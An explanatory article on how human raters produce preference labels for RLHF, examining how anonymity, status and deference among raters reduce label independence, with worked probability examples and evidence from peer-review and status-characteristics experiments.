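# Anonymity, status and deference among human raters who provide AI training feedback

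## How preference labels are made and why their independence matters

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them partly on human judgements. In the most common version of the task, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. The recorded choice is a preference label. The company uses thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by predicting which ones raters will prefer. The company then trains the language model further to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

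Most raters have colleagues, supervisors and reviewers. Whoever organises the work decides whether raters can see one another's names, ranks and answers, and that decision can change the labels. A company that pays five people to judge the same pair of responses wants five independent judgments. If four of them follow the fifth, the company gets something closer to one judgment, but the five matching labels look the same as if the raters had agreed independently.

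### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters have judged the same outputs, the company combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. It then trains a reward model on the combined answers and uses that model's scores to fine-tune the language model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the labels themselves, but they depend just as much on the quality of the labels.

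A preference label carries little information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces that range from a choice between two responses to an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Even when raters record how strongly they prefer one response, developers often reduce the label to A or B before training. The label is also only relative, so if both responses are wrong, the rater still picks the less bad one.

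A rater can produce many labels in one sitting. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, OpenAI asked each rater for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking. Nine responses make 36 pairs, all based on one person's reading on one occasion, so a misreading of the prompt can affect all of them.

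In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the standard procedure: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They worry that people often invent an opinion on the spot, which undermines the first assumption. A rater who gives a colleague's answer undermines the second, because the label records someone else's preference even though the rater may well have one.

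### Company, contractor, rater, reviewer

Raters usually work for a contractor rather than the company whose model they judge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that supply specialists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor alone has found part-time work of this kind for tens of thousands of specialists, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which Chalkidis quotes, mentions "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers on its projects.

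The buyer and the contractor first agree on written instructions, which can be long and full of corner cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert gives six weeks as a typical delivery period and about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Calibration also teaches everyone on the project the same habits.

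The fullest public account of work inside such a contractor is the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), which draws on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company that rates Google's AI products. GlobalLogic divides its raters into "generalist raters", whose pay starts at $16 an hour, and "super raters", whose pay starts at $21. One worker described being given a prompt and two responses and choosing the response that better fits the guidelines. Other raters then receive the same case, and if their answers differ, they meet to reach consensus. One worker said that the more domineering rater tended to win. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, some of this work is evaluation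 rather than training data, but the raters' situation is the same either way.

For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, at least two people at the contractor reviewed each annotation, in addition to automated checks. Together, the contractor and the research team discarded about half of all annotations. This kind of filtering gives raters a reason to guess what reviewers want to see.

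Raters often know very little about the company that will use their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a Mercor worker under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of what made an answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed what they wrote. Managers referred to the AI company only as "the client". Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) adds that Mercor's contractors work under heavy non-disclosure agreements.

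Katya's task also shows how the work has been changing. By 2026 contractors pay experts both to compare pairs of responses and to write rubrics, which are scoring guides that developers use to train and grade models. Companies also use AI systems to produce labels, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. Deference can still do harm when experts write rubrics, because if an expert writes down what a senior colleague would want, that judgement affects the score of every response graded with the rubric.

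### One label or several

A company can pay for one label per comparison or, at greater cost, for several. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the InstructGPT project collected only one label for most comparisons because of cost. The project had about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Single labels still seem to be ordinary practice for training data, though the evidence is indirect. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a training method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. For the training set, the experimenters picked one of the four labels at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looked for datasets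 with several labels and found many in which each rater had judged a different set of responses, and one in which most comparisons had a single labeller.

Nvidia's public datasets are the main exception. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required three to five independent raters for each of more than 40,000 comparisons and drew on over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They kept the three answers closest to one another and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. Their agreement statistic was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, which they credit partly to the filtering. Developers of the large closed models give almost no detail in their recent documentation on how they collect human labels, and Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI on hiring or selecting raters after the InstructGPT paper.

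Independence matters even when each comparison gets only one label, because a reward model pools labels across comparisons. If a thousand raters make unrelated mistakes on different prompts, the mistakes tend to cancel, but if they all lean towards what one team leader is known to like, the reward model learns that bias. With one label per comparison, there is also no second label to check the first against.

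### What raters can know about one another

Three facts about other people can reach a rater.

- **Identity.** The rater knows who the others are. Raters who share a chat channel under their own names know this, and so do raters who meet to settle a disagreement.
- **Rank.** The rater knows that somebody is more senior or more expert. A job title such as "super rater" is enough, and so is the bare fact that a message comes from a reviewer. Anything that carries this information is a status cue.
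- **Answers.** The rater knows what somebody else chose, or what the group as a whole chose, before giving an answer or while still free to change it.

An organiser can reveal a rater's name, status or labels without revealing the others. A screen might show that "an expert" chose response A without naming the expert. Two friends on the same project might never see each other's labels.

The rater's own identity can be hidden from some people and not from others. Peer anonymity means that raters cannot identify one another, although the organiser may know who they all are. A project can also hide the rater's identity from the reviewer who judges the label, and the contractor can hide it from the client, the AI company that buys the labels. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google, told Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* that the public should know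 such workers are treated as "little more than employee ID numbers". A rater who is anonymous to the client may still be known by name to the supervisor who decides whether there is work next week. Anonymity from that supervisor probably matters most for getting honest labels.

### Why people change their answers

In their classic 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named two reasons people abandon an answer after learning what someone else thinks. Informational influence means taking another person's answer as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, which raters do to win approval or avoid a penalty. A rater who sees that a chemist preferred response B and concludes that B's chemistry must be right has yielded to informational influence. A rater who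 still thinks A is better, but enters B because the reviewer rejects work that doesn't match the reviewer's taste, has yielded to normative influence.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the difference on 101 students, who had to say which of three lines matched a given line. The task was easy, but on 24 of 36 trials the student first learned that three other participants had all given the same wrong answer. Those participants worked for the experimenters or did not exist. Students who sat face to face with the others and answered aloud went along with the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who were separated by partitions and answered by pressing buttons went along 5.92 times. Another group also had partitions and buttons, but was promised theatre tickets for the teams with the fewest errors. Students in that group went along 12.47 times.

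The groups were small, with 13 to 15 students in each of these conditions, and judging the length of a line is very different from judging two essays about tax law. Some students also failed to grasp that they were anonymous, which probably reduced the difference. Still, anonymity lowered conformity somewhat, while a shared reward of theatre tickets more than doubled it among people who could not see one another. Hiding names therefore does not remove normative influence if the payment scheme reintroduces it.

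### Independence, and two ways to lose it

Two raters are independent if, for a given item, knowing whether one made an error doesn't help you predict whether the other did. If two independent raters each give the correct answer with probability *p*, the chance that both are correct is *p* × *p*. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states the condition for a group of any size: once the true answer is fixed, the chance of any pattern of private judgements is the product of the chances of the individual judgements. Independent raters will still agree often, because they are looking at the same two responses and each is right more often than not, but independence rules out agreement beyond that.

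The independence condition comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If voters choose between two options, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. This is the usual reason for buying more than one label. The effect can weaken or even reverse when voters follow opinion leaders or share sources of information, according to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), and both happen in rating work.

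Following a leader is deference, which means giving another person's answer instead of your own because of who they are or what they can do to you. A rater may defer because they trust a senior colleague's judgment or because they fear that colleague's review, and the labels are the same either way.

Shared training and guidelines make raters commit the same errors even if they never meet. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much, sometimes telling users that a simple question had no single answer when it plainly had one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have responded by rewarding hedging, which the reward model then learned to reward. Wang and colleagues saw another possible case in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where raters from the contractor Scale AI tended to call one response clearly better, while raters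 from a second contractor, Translated, gave more hedged verdicts. Scale AI might have trained its raters to be decisive, but the difference might also have arisen because Translated handled the non-English prompts, which may have been easier. The data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The two causes need different remedies. An organiser can stop raters from deferring to one another by hiding their names, ranks and answers, but this won't correct a guideline that misleads them all. A company wouldn't want to abolish common guidelines, because without them each rater would answer a slightly different question, so it has to find the mistakes in the guidelines some other way.

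### Five raters, one of them senior

A small calculation shows how much deference can reduce accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, although "correct" is hard to define for a preference. Five raters judge each comparison, and each is right 70% of the time.

Start with independent raters. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
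- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Any two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Now suppose one of the five is senior, and each of the other four tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the senior's answer or judge for themselves. The senior is right 70% of the time, the same as everyone else. This is a small version of the opinion-leader model that Karge analyses, except that this leader also votes.

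When the senior is right, each of the other four raters is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The majority is then right if at least two of these four are right, which has probability 1 − 0.15⁴ − 4 × 0.85 × 0.15³ = 0.988.

When the senior rater is wrong, each of the other four is right only if they judge independently and correctly, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The majority is then right only if at least three of those four are right, which has probability 4 × 0.35³ × 0.65 + 0.35⁴ = 0.126.

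The senior is right 70% of the time, so the majority is right with probability 0.7 × 0.988 + 0.3 × 0.126, or about 73%, down from 84%.

Agreement rose from 58% to 73%, even though the majority vote became less accurate. The senior rater agrees with any one of the others with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.79, and there are four such pairs. Any two of the others agree with probability 0.7 × (0.85² + 0.15²) + 0.3 × (0.35² + 0.65²) = 0.685, and there are six such pairs. The average over all ten pairs is 0.727.

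Agreement rates count shared mistakes the same as shared correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, but this does not solve the problem. If A and B are each the correct answer half the time, copying raises kappa from 0.16 to 0.45. Checking each rater against an answer key would not reveal the copying either, because each of the four copiers is still right 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70). A manager tracking both figures would see steady individual accuracy and much better consistency.

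The senior alone would be right 70% of the time. Adding four independent raters raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, while adding four who copy the senior half the time raises it by three. Adding still more raters who copy this often eventually erases that gain, because as the group grows, the majority converges on the senior's opinion and its accuracy settles at 70%. Karge gives the condition under which large groups avoid this. With two options and raters who are right 70% of the time, the raters must copy less than about 29% of the time.

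Senior raters are sometimes senior because they are better, and copying them can then help. If the other four raters are as accurate as before, copying starts to improve the majority label once the senior is right about 88% of the time. When the senior is right 90% of the time, copying raises the majority's accuracy by about one point, from 89% to 90%. But the senior alone would also have scored 90%, so the company could have matched that accuracy by buying only the senior's label.

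The damage also depends on how the raters' judgments are related, which an average can hide. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a result by Kaniovski that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracy. The five raters can illustrate a similar effect. Suppose nobody copies anybody, but on 35% of comparisons a guideline leads all five to the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the rest, they judge independently.

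| | Each rater right | Majority right | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent raters | 70% | 84% | 58% |
| Four copy the senior half the time | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| A guideline fixes all five answers on 35% of comparisons | 70% | 79% | 73% |

The last two rows have identical average agreement and differ by six points in accuracy.

Real labels seldom have an answer key to check them against. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) compared raters' choices between two summaries with those of OpenAI's researchers. A single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched them 77% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent and the researchers always right, the majority should have matched them 81% of the time. Shared errors among the raters could explain the shortfall. So could the researchers'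 own errors, since they agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another. Discussion may have helped them find the better summary, or some of them may have given way to others, and the agreement rate would look the same in both cases.

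## Deciding whose judgement a label should record

When OpenAI's researchers discussed a comparison of two summaries and ended up agreeing, some of them may have deferred to a colleague. Whether that harmed the labels depends on what OpenAI wanted them to record. A junior researcher who adopted the team's view gave the right answer if OpenAI wanted to know which summary the research team preferred, but OpenAI lost a separate reading of the summaries if it wanted several.

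Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne does not discuss deference among raters, so the claims about it below are inferences from those roles.

### Extension: answering for the designers

In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. A rater tries to give the answer the designers would give, and the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. This question has no factually correct answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to customers.

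InstructGPT fits this description. In a passage Coyne quotes, its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater who liked exclamation marks but rated responses lower for using them because a researcher disliked them would have been doing the job correctly.

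A rater who follows a senior person is complying with the designers' wishes only if that person speaks for them. A senior rater at a contractor may never have met the designers and may only be guessing what they want. Copying that guess is still an error, because it deprives the company of an independent guess. A rater who is unsure what the designers want should ask one of them.

### Evidence: reporting on something outside the project

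In the evidence role, raters give the designers new information, such as whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine. Deference is then an error even when the senior person is right, because the company counts the copied label as a second opinion. A nurse who thinks the dose is too high but enters the pharmacist's answer hides a disagreement that could have exposed a mistake by the pharmacist. If pharmacists are more accurate, the company can give their labels more weight afterwards, but it can't recover the nurse's opinion.

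Raters can also supply evidence about what a community believes. Coyne's example is whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is itself offensive. The company needs to know how opinion divides on such questions, so Coyne recommends recording the share of raters on each side instead of only the majority's answer. Coyne also advises against using agreement statistics to check these labels, since members of a divided community ought to disagree.

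Deference can reverse the result of a poll of raters. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find a response offensive and 40 don't. If half of each group copies a senior rater who finds it harmless, 30 raters will label it "offensive" and 70 will label it "harmless".

Some projects ask outsiders to predict a community's opinion. For *ComPO* (2024), researchers asked raters which of two answers would receive more upvotes in a particular Reddit forum. Raters who didn't belong to the forum first spent five to ten minutes browsing it and its upvote counts. Agreement among the raters was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newcomer might well predict better by copying a long-standing member, but the researchers would then count the member's prediction twice.

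### Authority: having a say of one's own

In the authority role, a rater's answer counts because of who the rater is. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether the chatbot should state it is contested and affects the public. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding public input on such questions.

A lone rater has no such authority. According to Coyne, a group of raters can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company consents to their having it. Deferring to a senior person is then an error because it gives that person extra votes. Their greater knowledge doesn't justify the extra votes, just as it wouldn't in an election.

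Raters can still influence one another. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, and legislators try to persuade each other. Raters are still exercising their own judgement when they change sides because of a good argument, but not when they do so because of someone's job title.

Few commercial projects seem likely to meet Coyne's conditions. Coyne also warns that a company might claim to rely on experts or the public while keeping control itself, which would make it look less responsible for harmful outputs than it is. Deference among raters could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If raters follow reviewers who know the client's taste, the labels record the client's own preferences, though the client may believe it has consulted outsiders.

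### Asking for an opinion or supplying a rubric

Raters don't know which role they have unless someone tells them. The instructions for InstructGPT's raters were to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. A rater who is unsure which to apply has an obvious reason to find out what a senior colleague does.

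Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) were unusually explicit in asking raters for their own judgement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment, a public dataset that Meta collected in 2025, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. The instructions told raters to choose the best of four responses according to their personal opinion, and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." They also told raters not to let social media trends or news articles influence them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides.

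For *CommunityBench* (2026), researchers gave almost the opposite instruction. They told three raters to compare pairs of responses and choose the one that better fitted a written profile of an online community, setting aside personal bias and judging by the profile alone. A rater who found response A more sensible still had to choose B if B sounded more like the community.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) documents a fuller rubric. Three graduate students scored chatbot responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used the same rubric text as the study's AI judges, including five-point scales from an earlier paper. None was an author, but all three belonged to the authors' research group and had joined by direct invitation. A rater in that position might easily ask a senior member of the group how to read an unclear line. The answer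 settles what the line means only if that senior member wrote the rubric.

The type of instruction also determines how an organiser can check the work. If raters follow a rubric, a reviewer can call a label wrong and point to the line it breaks, but if they were asked for their opinion, a reviewer who "corrects" the label replaces the very judgement the project set out to collect. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing attention on items where taste hardly mattered. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one response would be an essay, while the others dealt with a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. They removed more than 350 raters who failed several quality or performance checks.

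They also asked raters to explain 28% of their choices in writing during the main phase. Auditors graded the quality of samples of these explanations, but not the choices themselves. Even so, a rater who expects an audit may choose whichever response is easier to defend, and a rule against outside influence doesn't remove that incentive. Because all the raters received the same instructions, the dataset can't be used to measure how much difference the rule made.

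### Raters who have no settled view

Telling raters to give a personal opinion assumes that they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two public datasets in *Position*, the conference version of their paper on human preferences in RLHF. In one of these, PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the responses. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

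Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. These judgements are the researchers' own interpretations. Of the 44 cases, only four concerned contested values, while 18 concerned greetings, thanks and other small talk, where inconsistency does little harm.

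The other dataset was PluriHarms, whose raters scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent raters change a panel's verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio meant that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. They split the raters at the median ratio and simulated panels of five for every prompt, drawn from all the raters, the more consistent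 half or the less consistent half. Each panel classed the prompt as harmful or not by majority vote, using a cut-off score of 50.

The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its detailed results are given as counts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, and panels of only inconsistent raters flipped 11. If the 18.6% is based on the 17 flips alone, there were about 91 prompts. If it includes both sets of flips, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Filtering therefore changed somewhere between 11% and 19% of verdicts.

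The paper's other headline figure, a shift of 13 points in the average rating, is the gap between the two halves. The consistent raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. If the halves contributed equal numbers of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency may also misclassify careful raters. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 varies a lot within the theme, so they may be put in the inconsistent half. The simulation shows that a panel's verdict depends on which raters the organiser keeps, but it doesn't establish that the excluded raters had no opinion. The repeated items are better evidence of that.

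A rater without a settled view is more easily swayed by someone else's. Suppose a rater is 55% confident that A is better, then learns that a colleague chose B, and believes that colleague is right 70% of the time. If the rater treats the colleague's answer as independent evidence, confidence in A falls to 0.55 × 0.3 / (0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7), or 34%, and the rater should switch to B. A rater who began 90% confident would still be 79% confident and should stay with A. Normative influence probably works in a similar way, since it is easier to give up an opinion you barely hold.

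This would make a shared cue particularly harmful on items where raters have no real preference, because answers that might otherwise be roughly random would all lean towards the same senior person's choice. This is an inference, because Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings across occasions and wordings without showing raters anyone else's answer. Choice-blindness experiments, in which people often fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice, also suggest it. But a rater who doesn't care about an item might ignore the cue.

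### Sorting a project's items

Coyne recommends splitting rating work into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. An organiser could do this in five steps before deciding what raters may see.

1. **Split the question.** Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child. Response A states the right dose curtly, and response B states too high a dose in a friendly tone. "Which is better?" mixes accuracy with tone, so ask about each separately. This costs more, and somebody must still decide how much each quality counts.
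2. **Ask what would settle a disagreement.** If a reference book or a survey of some community would settle it, the label is evidence. If a decision by the designers would settle it, the label is an extension of their judgement. If nothing would settle it and the answer affects the public, the item is a candidate for authority.
3. **Ask whether the company would overrule a unanimous panel.** If it would do so simply because it preferred the other answer, the label is an extension, whatever the instructions say. Authority also requires a representative panel and a company willing to be bound by it.
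4. **Look for items on which people have no settled view.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that for important datasets the same raters should judge 20–30% of the items again after one or two weeks. If several raters reverse themselves on an item, rewrite it or drop it. Consistency alone doesn't rule out deference, because a rater who always gives the team leader's known preference will pass.
5. **Word the question to match the role.** Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extension and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence about a community. For authority, the question can be whether the system should be able to produce the output at all.

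Raters judging the tone of the ibuprofen answer should be able to see what the designers have decided in similar cases. They need a reference book to check the dose, and they should give their own answer on it before they learn what a senior colleague thinks.

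## Deciding whether raters see one another's names and ranks

If the raters checking the ibuprofen dose disagree after each has recorded an answer, the organiser may ask them to discuss it. The organiser then has to decide whether a nurse who thinks the dose is too high should know that the person defending it is a pharmacist, a "super rater" or the colleague who ran the training. Scientific peer review is a close parallel, because several people score the same paper separately and then discuss it.

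### The UAI 2022 trial

*A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other in peer review discussions* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a computer science conference that publishes full papers. The researchers randomly assigned every paper and every reviewer to a named or an anonymous condition, then matched reviewers to papers within the same condition. Reviewers in the named condition could see who else was reviewing their paper. After withdrawals, the named condition had 310 papers and the anonymous condition had 322, with 289 reviewers in each.

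Each paper had three or four reviewers, who first wrote their reviews and scores separately. They didn't learn whether the discussion would be anonymous until it opened, so names probably didn't affect the first scores. The reviewers then typed comments on a forum and could revise their scores. A meta-reviewer, whose job is like that of a journal's associate editor, decided whether to accept the paper.

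The researchers counted professors, research scientists and research engineers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. For the papers with at least one reviewer of each kind, 242 in each condition, they checked whose first score was closest to the final decision. This was whoever had scored an accepted paper highest or a rejected paper lowest.

| Whose first score was closest to the decision | Named | Anonymous |
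|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 122 papers (50%) | 96 papers (40%) |
| Junior reviewers only | 60 papers (25%) | 70 papers (29%) |
| A tie between senior and junior | 60 papers (25%) | 76 papers (31%) |

To test the difference, the researchers scored each paper +1 if only seniors were closest, −1 if only juniors were, and 0 for a tie. The average score was 0.26 with names and 0.11 without. If names made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04).

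This is decent evidence of a modest effect, but it has limitations. The measure is crude because an accepted paper is credited to its most enthusiastic reviewer even if every reviewer wanted to accept it. Each reviewer handled about four papers, so one forceful professor could account for several of the 242. Senior reviewers also wrote 63% of the reviews in the named condition and 60% in the anonymous one, so by chance alone they would be closest slightly more often in the named condition. This imbalance could explain some of the ten-point gap, but it looks too small to explain all of it.

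The trial also did not measure whether the decisions were correct. Rastogi and colleagues call the seniors' extra influence "undue", but nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. The conference accepted almost the same share of papers in both conditions, 36.7% with names and 36.0% without. If professors judge papers better than students do, the named discussions may have produced better decisions. The researchers suggest that a fuller test would use papers with known flaws, though writing and reviewing such papers would take a lot of work.

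Meta-reviewers saw the reviewers' names in both conditions. If they tended to side with professors, that would have raised the seniors' share in both, so the 40% figure doesn't show what happens when nobody knows anyone's rank. The gap between the conditions probably came from the reviewers, who may have revised their scores or argued differently once they knew who they were talking to.

### Who spoke, and how it felt

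Reviewers in the UAI trial posted more when anonymous, 0.53 comments per reviewer and paper against 0.46 when named (p = 0.051), and the increase came mainly from senior reviewers. They posted 0.49 times per paper when anonymous and 0.40 times when named, while junior reviewers posted 0.58 and 0.57 times. This doesn't support the common argument that anonymity is needed because junior people keep quiet in front of their seniors. Perhaps senior reviewers who are named think one comment is enough, or would rather not contradict an acquaintance, but the trial's results don't show which.

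When names were visible, juniors commented as often as before and seniors commented less, but decisions moved towards the seniors' views. A manager who checked for deference by counting comments would have missed it.

Conference organisers have also worried that anonymity makes people rude. The researchers had an open language model, Vicuna 13B, score every comment for politeness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.73 without names and 3.71 with them. Two scorings of the same comment had a correlation of only 0.42, so the model could have missed a small difference, but a large drop in politeness would probably have shown up. Meta-reviewers and conference chairs could still see who had written each comment, which may have kept people civil.

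A survey about the discussions drew responses from 132 reviewers, fewer than a quarter of the total. Those who had been named reported feeling slightly more comfortable expressing an opinion (4.10 out of 5, against 3.85), the opposite of what advocates of anonymity would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Asked what should matter most in setting the policy, reviewers and meta-reviewers ranked the safety to express an opinion first and protection from identity-related bias second. On balance, they slightly favoured hiding names.

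The survey also asked about dishonest behaviour that resulted from reviewers seeing one another's names, and 12 of 167 respondents (7%) had encountered it. Eleven of the 12 had encountered it at another venue, so the figure is a rough count over people's careers, not a rate for named discussions. Some described reviewers' names leaking to a paper's authors, who then pressed for a good review. Two others described famous researchers using their stature to win arguments, which is closer to the problem in rating work. Hiding names doesn't always prevent that, because some respondents had seen well-known researchers identify themselves in supposedly anonymous discussions.

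Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions* that later computer science conferences have drawn on the results and leaned towards anonymity.

### Why rank changes a judgement

Sociologists had long observed that high-ranking people talk more in groups and get their way more often. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971) proposed an explanation in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*. A status characteristic is an attribute, such as education or military rank, that people value more in one form than another and from which they infer other things about a person. Members of a group use it to guess who will be good at the task. Those guesses affect whom they ask for an opinion, who volunteers one, whose suggestions they praise and who backs down in a disagreement.

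The theory's strongest assumption is that people treat rank as relevant unless they have a specific reason not to. Someone may know that being a professor has nothing to do with basketball, but on an unfamiliar task they don't know whether rank matters, so they assume the higher-ranking person is more capable. A rater who sees that a colleague is a "super rater" will probably assume the colleague is better at judging poems, even if the contractor awarded the title for speed.

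In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published one of the studies behind the theory, on B-26 bomber crews. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, pilots influenced the crew's decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was objectively wrong. It also held when the task was unrelated to flying, such as making up a story about an ambiguous stimulus.

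Deference to rank persists in modern cockpits. Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, asked 17 student pilots who were about to qualify whether to continue or abandon a landing in each of 50 scenarios. The students decided first alone, then alongside a uniformed Airbus A380 captain, who followed a script and chose to land in all but the most extreme cases. They were more willing to risk landing when the captain was there. The sample was small, and because every student decided alone first, practice may explain some of the change.

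Bomber crews know one another, and a gunner may have good reasons not to annoy the pilot, so Berger and colleagues tested the effect of rank alone. They told each of 180 Air Force staff sergeants that an unseen partner was either a captain or an airman third class. They said the partner came from a distant unit, so that neither could give the other orders. The sergeant looked at a large rectangle made of small black and white rectangles and decided which colour covered more area, a question designed to have no clear answer. He then saw his partner's supposed choice, which the experimenters controlled, and made a final choice.

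A third of the sergeants knew only their partner's rank. They kept their own answer 81% of the time with an airman and 75% with a captain. Another third also learned that they had scored higher than the airman or lower than the captain on an army classification test. They kept their answers 82% of the time with an airman and 74% with a captain. The rest learned both how their scores compared and that people with higher scores did better on the rectangles. They kept their answers 88% of the time with an airman and 74% with a captain.

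The effect of rank alone is small. Using the averages and spreads in the paper, the gap between how sergeants treated captains and airmen when they knew only the rank is about 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. It grows to 2.7 standard errors with the test scores and 4.1 with the statement that the scores mattered. The extra information mostly made sergeants listen less to airmen and hardly changed how they treated captains. Showing rank on a rating project might therefore do as much harm by making senior raters ignore their juniors as by making juniors defer. The experiment had no partner of equal rank, so it can't show how much of the original gap came from deferring to captains and how much from discounting airmen.

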